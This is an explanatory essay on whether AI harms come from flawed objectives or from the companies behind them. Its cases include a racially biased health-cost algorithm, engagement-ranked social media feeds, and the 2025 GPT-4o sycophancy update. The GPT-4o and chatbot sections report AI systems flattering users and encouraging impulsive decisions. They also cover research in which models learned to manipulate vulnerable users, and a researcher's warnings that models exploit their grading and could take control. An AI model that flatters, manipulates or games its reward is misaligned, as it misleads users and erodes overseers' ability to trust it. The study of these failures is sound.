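Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later medical records, all of which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

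The cost predictions showed almost no such gap. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less when the particular illnesses were also the same. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower overall spending, including difficulty with transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when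 randomly assigned a Black doctor.

### What changing the target did

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract calls this "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the share of Black patients who got help.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could have as input in advance, so the figure is an ideal rather than an estimate of what a new model would achieve.

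They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. These models are a better guide to what a developer could do. The table describes the patients each model ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients as a share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
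| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But that group accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures is well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

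After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and left the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

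Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that the target produced most of the disparity in scores. Some improvement was expected, though, because the new target included health and success was measured by counting illnesses. The 84% figure also comes from a test on existing records. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the product, but they had no results from patients selected using a revised score.

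The researchers also did not follow the patients whom the original algorithm passed over, so it is unknown how many of them became more ill as a result. They did show that a system in use gave sicker people lower priority, which is itself a harm if the programme is worth having.

### The response from regulators and researchers

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on October 25, 2019, the day the study appeared in *Science*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm and that the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or to stop using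 it.

New York's later rules on AI in insurance cover underwriting and pricing, not how a hospital chooses patients for extra nursing. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes a July 2024 memo that requires insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect, and take responsibility for tools they buy from others. Such an assessment would probably have revealed the problem with a proxy such as cost, if the insurer compared the scores with something other than cost.

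Researchers have also tried to make bad targets easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity and tests it on the choice between cost and illness as a training target. The test used 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, or about 3% of the available data. Because the check needs so little data, a developer can run it before committing to a target. The tool still needs candidate targets to compare, so someone must already have recorded a better measure than cost.

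### The dispute over the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the problem as a choice of label and conclude that "label biases are fixable". The but-for test supports them, because changing the target brought many more Black patients into the selected group even though the patients, the unequal spending and the inputs stayed the same. The researchers are also right that this fix needs no new statistical technique, though it does need people who understand health care well enough to construct a better target.

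Ruha Benjamin, in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, welcomed the study but objected to how it described the cause. In her view, Black patients do not "cost less" so much as they are "valued less". She criticised the researchers for attributing Black patients' lower use of care to "something about the interactions" between them and the health system rather than to racism. She argued that the same tool might work similarly for everyone if people and institutions valued Black patients more.

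Her account also passes the but-for test. If hospitals had spent the same amount on equally ill patients in both groups, cost would have been a much fairer guide to illness, and the original algorithm would have ranked the groups more similarly. Nobody can run that experiment, but this result follows from the finding that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the invented example, raising spending on the second group to $1,000 per illness would lower its threshold from 10 illnesses to 8 without changing the model.

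The accounts therefore differ less on the facts than on how much each repair would achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves list discrimination among the likely reasons for the spending gap. A new training target would help more Black patients get into one programme, but they would still receive less care than equally ill White patients everywhere else. Equal care would remove both problems, but software developers cannot provide it.

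In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) take a middle position. They attribute the lower costs to systemic racism and want developers to model explicitly how such causes shape the data. They also warn that where demographic differences affect nearly every piece of information, an algorithm may only hide the problems of a system that needs to change.

The corrected target, a count of chronic illnesses, is also a proxy that unequal care can distort. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses depend partly on clinicians' judgement and available resources, and that proxy outcomes may reflect access to care. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, a model that predicts the count will still underestimate their needs, and the true gap at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8.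 The study's blood tests and blood pressure readings partly avoid this problem because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but a patient still has to see someone to have them taken.

Kroll and colleagues treat the case as a failure to perceive risk. They say the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* similarly suggests gaps in knowledge among data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians. It adds that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, though the manufacturer's national replication reduces that limitation.

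An outside check might have led to better perception. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argue that a model can be accurate and formally fair but still rest on a poor representation of what matters. They want ethics committees and other reviewers to make researchers justify their targets as well as show that their models perform well.

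Whether the developers would have chosen another target if they had understood the problem is harder to answer for this account. The manufacturer's willingness to replicate the study and test a new index suggests that they might have. But predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison. Knowing about the risk may not have been enough to change the target while the company's customers and evaluators still wanted accurate cost predictions.

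## Are harms from engagement-driven feeds and chatbots failures of the objective or of the companies?

The developers of the care-management algorithm could switch from predicting cost to predicting illness and still have a product to sell. A social media company would find such a change harder. It trains its software to predict clicks, comments and shares because people who do these things stay on the site, where the company sells their attention to advertisers. A chatbot company similarly depends on people liking the answers enough to come back. Both the technical and the institutional accounts can therefore explain any resulting harm, because the software maximised a number that only partly tracked what users wanted and the company had a financial reason to choose that number.

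### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, a model estimates how likely that person is to respond to each available post in various ways. The ranker combines these estimates into one score and puts the highest scores at the top:

$$\text{score}(u, t) = \sum_{k} w_k \, p_k(u, t)$$

Here $p_k(u,t)$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ will take action $k$, such as replying, on post $t$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker used ten such predictions (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The weights Twitter published that month included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for negative feedback, such as muting the author.

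Suppose Twitter's model predicts that a reader has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The photo scores 0.1275. A taunt aimed at her political party, with chances of 3%, 1% and 4%, scores 0.565 and appears well above the photo. If Twitter had weighted replies the same as retweets, both posts would have scored 0.065. With the original weights, the taunt would have dropped just below the photo if the model had predicted a 0.6% chance of her muting its author.

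The model learns from past behaviour how likely a user is to reply to a post or react in other ways, but people at the company decide how much each reaction counts in the ranking. If they give replies a high weight, the feed can fill with taunts that provoke replies, even when the model predicts every reply correctly.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the ranker had chosen for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

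The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
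| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was a somewhat useful proxy, since people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. It failed mainly on politics, where the ranker selected tweets that people were less likely to want. Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking increased the time people spent on the site, so a company that measured only time would have seen an improvement.

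The researchers then simulated a feed with a different target. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed had less anger and hostility than Twitter's. But most of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People mostly preferred not to hear from their opponents, which made the feed more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this increase in one-sidedness. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, so it can't show what a platform with millions of posts could offer.

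The study covers one platform in one month, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. It is still good evidence that the ranking itself made a difference, because it compared each person's ranked feed with their own chronological feed. It doesn't show whether the difference lasts.

### Experiments that changed what people saw

The best-known attempt to measure lasting effects found almost none. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These volunteers spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, including their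 feelings about the other party, did not change significantly.

One reason may be that the chronological feed, besides removing the preference for engaging posts, showed volunteers more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, which could have cancelled out some of the benefit. Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison was probably better than usual.

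Milli and colleagues also note that changing one person's feed doesn't change anyone else's, and publishers keep writing for the usual ranking algorithm. If ranking causes harm by changing what politicians and newspapers write, an experiment on individual readers will miss it.

Switching off a ranker may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. People who moved the other way did not shift back, apparently because users of the ranked feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after the switch. Neither move significantly affected how people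 felt about the opposing party.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did change users' feelings towards the other party, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, then moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days before the 2024 election. Showing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more made them about two points colder. The effect is small, but the researchers altered only the suspected cause, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once.

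Together, the experiments show that ranking changes what people see and how much time they spend on the platform. Its effect on their politics seems modest and depends on exactly what changes. Blaming a company or its objective for a country's divisions requires evidence that the feed caused much of them.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company cited research that talking with friends is better for people than passively reading or watching. It was also worried that users had been commenting and posting less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe the new scores in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. These points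 were then multiplied according to how closely the people involved were connected.

Comments had an obvious weakness as a proxy for friendly contact, because people also comment on posts that make them furious. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed their messages to suit the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative. That is only the party's estimate, but an experiment on individual readers would miss this kind of effect.

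The documents also show that staff had tested removing the extra boost for posts that the model expected people to reshare, and that this reduced misinformation about politics and health. In April 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to the change for those subjects but resisted applying it more widely if it would noticeably reduce the interactions the company was counting. Facebook replied to the reporting that political divisions had grown for decades before it existed, which is true but does not answer the criticism of that decision.

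Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" emoji in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. In the narrow sense this was a repair to the objective, since Facebook changed one number in a formula. But data scientists had linked angry reactions to bad content by 2019, and nothing technical prevented the company from acting sooner, so the ​delay had an institutional cause.

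The Facebook case supports the institutional account more strongly than the care-management algorithm does. Facebook's own staff had measured the harm and tested a fix, but nobody has shown that the algorithm's manufacturer understood the racial gap before outsiders measured it.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when an update made it flatter its users. OpenAI has published two accounts of the update, which are unusually detailed but come from the company at fault.

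OpenAI first trains a language model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write answers like those that earned high rewards. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

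Suppose, for example, that the main signal rates a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals rates the flattering answer 0.15 higher. Engineers who tested each new signal separately would see no problem, because the candid answer would still earn more reward. With both signals added, the flattering answer earns 0.10 more reward, so training pushes the model towards it.

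The new model then did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. The small group of users who received it in an A/B test, a comparison with the existing version, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

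The update reached all users on April 25. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

| Step | Optimisation or management? |
|---|---|
| Adding user ratings to the reward | Management, since people chose the signal and its weight |
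| Making highly rated answers more likely | Optimisation |
| Launching without a test for flattery | Management |
| Preferring the new model because trial users liked it | Both |
| Overriding the testers' doubts | Management |
| Restoring the old model | Management |

The fourth step was a failure of both the objective and the company, because selecting a model for its popularity has the same effect as training it to be popular. OpenAI's managers were also optimising the proxy, but through one choice between two models instead of many small adjustments. The A/B test could not catch the fault because it measured the same short-term approval that had helped to cause it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

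The evidence for the managerial cause is firmer than for the technical one. If OpenAI had listened to the testers who had doubts, it would not have released the update. No one outside the company can say whether the model would have been fine without the rating signal, because OpenAI has not published a test that removed only that signal, and the rollback reversed every change at once. A hacker quoted by Fortune (2025) suggested that the model's hidden instructions may also have contributed. He claimed to have extracted the versions from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery.

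OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune. But *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the version OpenAI chose had done well in testing partly because users were more likely to return to it each day. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old one back for paying customers within days. A model's popularity can keep it in use even after its maker has identified a flaw.

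### What flattering answers do to people

Flattery is a predictable result of training on ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed the human judgements that developers use for this training and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of a high rating. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

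In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, only some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when just 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. This would barely affect an average over all users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's model has learned it.

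In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who read or received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person than those who received more critical advice. They also rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again.

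That last result matters most for choosing between the two accounts. If people like the answers that make them behave worse, then user ratings, repeat visits and subscriptions all reward the harm, so measuring satisfaction better would not help.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern for politics. After short conversations with a flattering chatbot, participants held more extreme views with more certainty. They enjoyed talking to it more than to a chatbot that disagreed with them, and tended to regard it as unbiased. Both studies measured opinions and intentions after brief exchanges. They did not follow people for months or show how flattery affects someone who is already unwell, which is the subject of many of the lawsuits.

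### What the courts call the defect

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

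Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American websites from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay. Scientific American describes the verdict as a finding that the companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks. Neither feature needs a trained model. Infinite scroll, for example, works the same way whether an algorithm ranks the posts or they appear in chronological order.

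Courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects ranking algorithms. In 2023 the federal judge handling many of these lawsuits let claims about weak parental controls proceed, but held that Section 230 blocked product-defect claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. Another appeals court, in Richmond, ruled in Facebook's favour in 2025 in a case about its ranking of extremist content. The lawyers chose the features that gave them the best chance of reaching a jury, so a verdict about autoplay is poor evidence that autoplay did more damage than the ranking.

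The largest settlement also deals mostly with features. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to a coalition of states, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal with 29 of the states. Users under 18 will have a default two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can lift, and will no longer see how many likes a post has. They will also be able to choose a non-personalised feed, according to *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, 2026).

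The optional feed is the only one of these terms that changes the ranking. Chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent in the 2020 experiment, so the optional feed may do the same for teenagers who choose it, but most people leave default settings alone. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2026) objects more broadly that Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so design that holds young people's attention is "the business model working as intended". On that view, Meta will look for other ways to hold attention once it has removed the listed features. The two-hour time limit would restrict this somewhat, because it applies whatever features Meta uses.

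Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict on the design because the last two defendants settled. Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled after that, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

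Chatbot cases raise a different problem, because the company's own software writes the words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her son. The judge was not prepared at that stage to accept the company's argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

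In August 2025 another family sued OpenAI over a death, and seven more complaints followed in November. The plaintiffs blame the design of GPT-4o, including its flattery and encouragement of emotional dependence, and also accuse the company of rushing its safety testing to beat a competitor. OpenAI denied responsibility in the August case, arguing that the user had broken its terms of use. The plaintiffs don't have to choose between the technical and the institutional account, because a product can be defective and its maker negligent, and the same complaint can allege both.

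### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield offer a way to connect the two accounts. A reward function assigns a value to everything a system might do, and they argue that developers unavoidably get some of these values wrong. They compare this with a contract between people, which also can't cover every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything and some of what they care about is too hard to measure or to prove in court.

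Contracts work despite their gaps because of the laws and customs around them. Suppose an employer pays a man to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in his way. The agreement does not mention the vase, but he walks around it because he knows what his employer would want and what would happen if he broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms around an instruction.

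In work that the paper draws on, the economists Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer who can measure only some of an employee's duties. Strong bonuses for the measured duties lead the employee to neglect the rest, so a weaker bonus or a flat wage may get better results. The equivalent for a feed would be to give predicted comments less weight, even if no one has found a good measure of friendship to replace them.

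Under this comparison, a bad objective is to be expected in both products, and the focus shifts to whoever was supposed to fill its gaps. At OpenAI, expert testers did this job. They noticed something that the reward and the metrics had missed, but they could not stop the launch. The company has since said it will let such judgements block a release even when the numbers look good. At Facebook, data scientists identified a gap and proposed a way to fill it, but managers limited the proposal to protect the measure.

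In one respect, the contract analogy fits Facebook less well, because a feed's users are not parties to the arrangement between the company and its ranker. A judge who fills a gap in a contract tries to work out what both parties meant, but nothing in this arrangement obliges the company to fill gaps in the users' favour. The company may also benefit from a gap, as when angry comments count towards its targets. That problem resembles the conflict between a principal and an agent, such as shareholders and a manager, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) also relates to misspecified rewards. In a feed, however, the managers have the conflict of interest, and it would remain even if the ranker followed their wishes perfectly.

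Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human judgements, puts more emphasis on technical causes. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. Part of his reasoning is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping, and that they are learning to exploit the grading, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said systems already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. GPT-4o's flattery, which earned approval without making the model more useful, is a mild example of the first problem. It is not evidence of a takeover, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

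Companies choose what to score, and OpenAI says that its choice of reward signals, and the weight it gives each, shape how a model behaves. This is a strong argument for blaming Facebook, where staff had already tested a better formula, but a weaker one where nobody knows how to write a better formula. If a model's work is too difficult for people to judge, even a well-intentioned company has to reward whatever looks right to the grader. Christiano expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Even then, companies would decide whether to keep training on a score they know to be faulty. Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research from being stolen.

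## How do institutional accounts explain AI harm?

Facebook's managers kept part of a ranking formula after their own staff had linked it to misinformation. Holding the company responsible for that requires no special theory. But researchers also give institutional explanations for harms that nobody in the organisation intended or foresaw, and for systems that did what their buyers wanted. Some of these researchers study how computer scientists frame problems, some study industrial disasters, and some ask who has the right to make decisions about other people's lives.

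### What the software's boundary leaves out

Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit called abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this goes wrong when the goal is fairness. Fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, so nobody can establish it by examining only the software inside. They describe five "traps", mostly using risk scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial:

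- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. A vendor can guarantee something about its scores, but judges follow the scores only some of the time.
- The portability trap is moving a tool to a place with different social arrangements. Generators and light bulbs designed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.
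- The formalism trap is reducing a contested idea to a formula. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, while firing the same worker for another reason may be legal. A measure that compares only outcomes can't tell the two apart.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour around a new tool. Judges who see a risk score at sentencing may think more about preventing another crime, which the score measures, and less about rehabilitation, which it doesn't.
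- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. If people miss court mainly because they are poor, help with travel might do more than a better score.

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its risk tool treats two groups equally, and the tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each. If judges release ten of those 20 in one group but only two in the other, the court detains ten people from the first group and 18 from the second. The court then treats the groups unequally even though the tool meets the vendor's guarantee.

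The portability trap resembles distribution shift but is broader. Methods for adapting a model to a new setting account for differences in inputs and labels, but not for differences in how people work there. In the invented sepsis case, retraining on charts from community hospitals would not have let the nurse override the score.

A technical researcher could reply that the model should be expanded to include the judge. Selbst and colleagues partly agree. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical ones, but they don't offer a rule for choosing which. Including everything, they say, would destroy the benefits of abstraction. Andrus, Dean and colleagues extend the traps to self-driving cars and other fields in *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021). They concede that knowing about the traps doesn't give anyone the tools to anticipate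 risks, and suggest working through the list in reverse, starting with whether to build anything at all.

Raji and Dobbe use real cases to support a wider account of AI harm, and their claim that reported causes are "hardly ever" a malfunction rests mainly on four of these cases. The clearest is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The effort to improve the algorithm exposed subscribers' viewing records, which led to a lawsuit.

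The other three cases fit an institutional explanation less well. Two are fatal crashes, of an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot, in which the software failed to recognise what was in front of it. The Tesla's system could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe discount these failures because everyone should have expected them, and federal investigators stressed poor supervision and the driver's overreliance on the system. Still, the Tesla driver would probably have lived if the car had detected the truck.

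The last case is a cancer adviser that IBM built for a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patients' records out of its training material, so it learned from guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to help. The hospital dropped it before any doctor used it to treat a patient. The privacy law was an institutional obstacle, but the overly general advice was also a technical shortcoming. The four cases show that a malfunction is rarely the only cause of harm, which is a weaker claim than saying it is "hardly ever" the cause.

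### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and are so closely linked that a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it. By "normal" he meant that these accidents are built into the system, not that they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds interactions.

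Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber seals on its booster rockets failed in the cold, and the crew died. Earlier flights had returned with damaged seals, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A hospital ward that stops its night checks could make the same mistake if no patient dies in the first month.

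Nancy Leveson, an engineer, treats safety as a matter of control. An organisation has to decide what must never happen and keep enforcing that limit on its people and machines. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes a passage in which she and a co-author attribute accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of safety-related constraints". On this view, an accident can happen even when no component has failed. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after their collision-avoidance devices instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. A human controller had told the first crew to descend, they obeyed him, and both planes descended. The devices worked, but the rules did not make it clear enough whether a pilot should follow the device's instruction or the controller's.

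Kroll and colleagues take six conditions from the study of such disasters and look for them in the AI industry:

| Condition | Earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Treating a benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives that outweigh safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who can't block a release |
| Constant rush | Chernobyl | Test versions that people come to depend on |
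| Suppressing bad news | Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | Chernobyl | Relying on filters to catch bad outputs |
| Passing responsibility down | Air France flight 447 | Making users or contractors answer for errors |

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users fits the second row closely, since expert testers had doubts but could not stop the launch. For much of the table, though, the evidence is only a resemblance, and AI products differ from reactors in ways that matter to Perrow's theory. OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, while the operators at Chernobyl had only seconds to react. The theory probably fits self-driving cars better than chatbots or hiring software.

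Not all safety researchers share Perrow's pessimism. Kroll and colleagues cite work on "high-reliability organisations", which keep good safety records despite unreliable equipment. Their example from the software industry is the error budget. A company decides in advance how much downtime a service may have, and delays new features once the service has used up that allowance. They argue that this works because managers commit to the limit before they face pressure to release. But companies have less reason to set a similar limit on wrongly rejecting job applicants, because those mistakes, unlike downtime, usually don't cost them money.

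Safety science also gives a reason to doubt repairs to single components. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares such repairs to the $14.5 billion flood-control system built after Hurricane Katrina. The broken levee was only one cause of nearly 1,400 deaths, alongside depleted public services and other failing infrastructure. The comparison supports repairing components too, because New Orleans did need better levees. The essay also presents the case for repairing the model, including the argument that some outputs are harmful wherever they appear.

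### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the accident could only be attributed to pilot error.

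Companies leave people to take the blame for a machine's mistakes when they answer safety concerns by putting a human "in the loop". People who only watch a machine lose concentration, and then have to take over when it fails. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and she misses it, her employer blames her.

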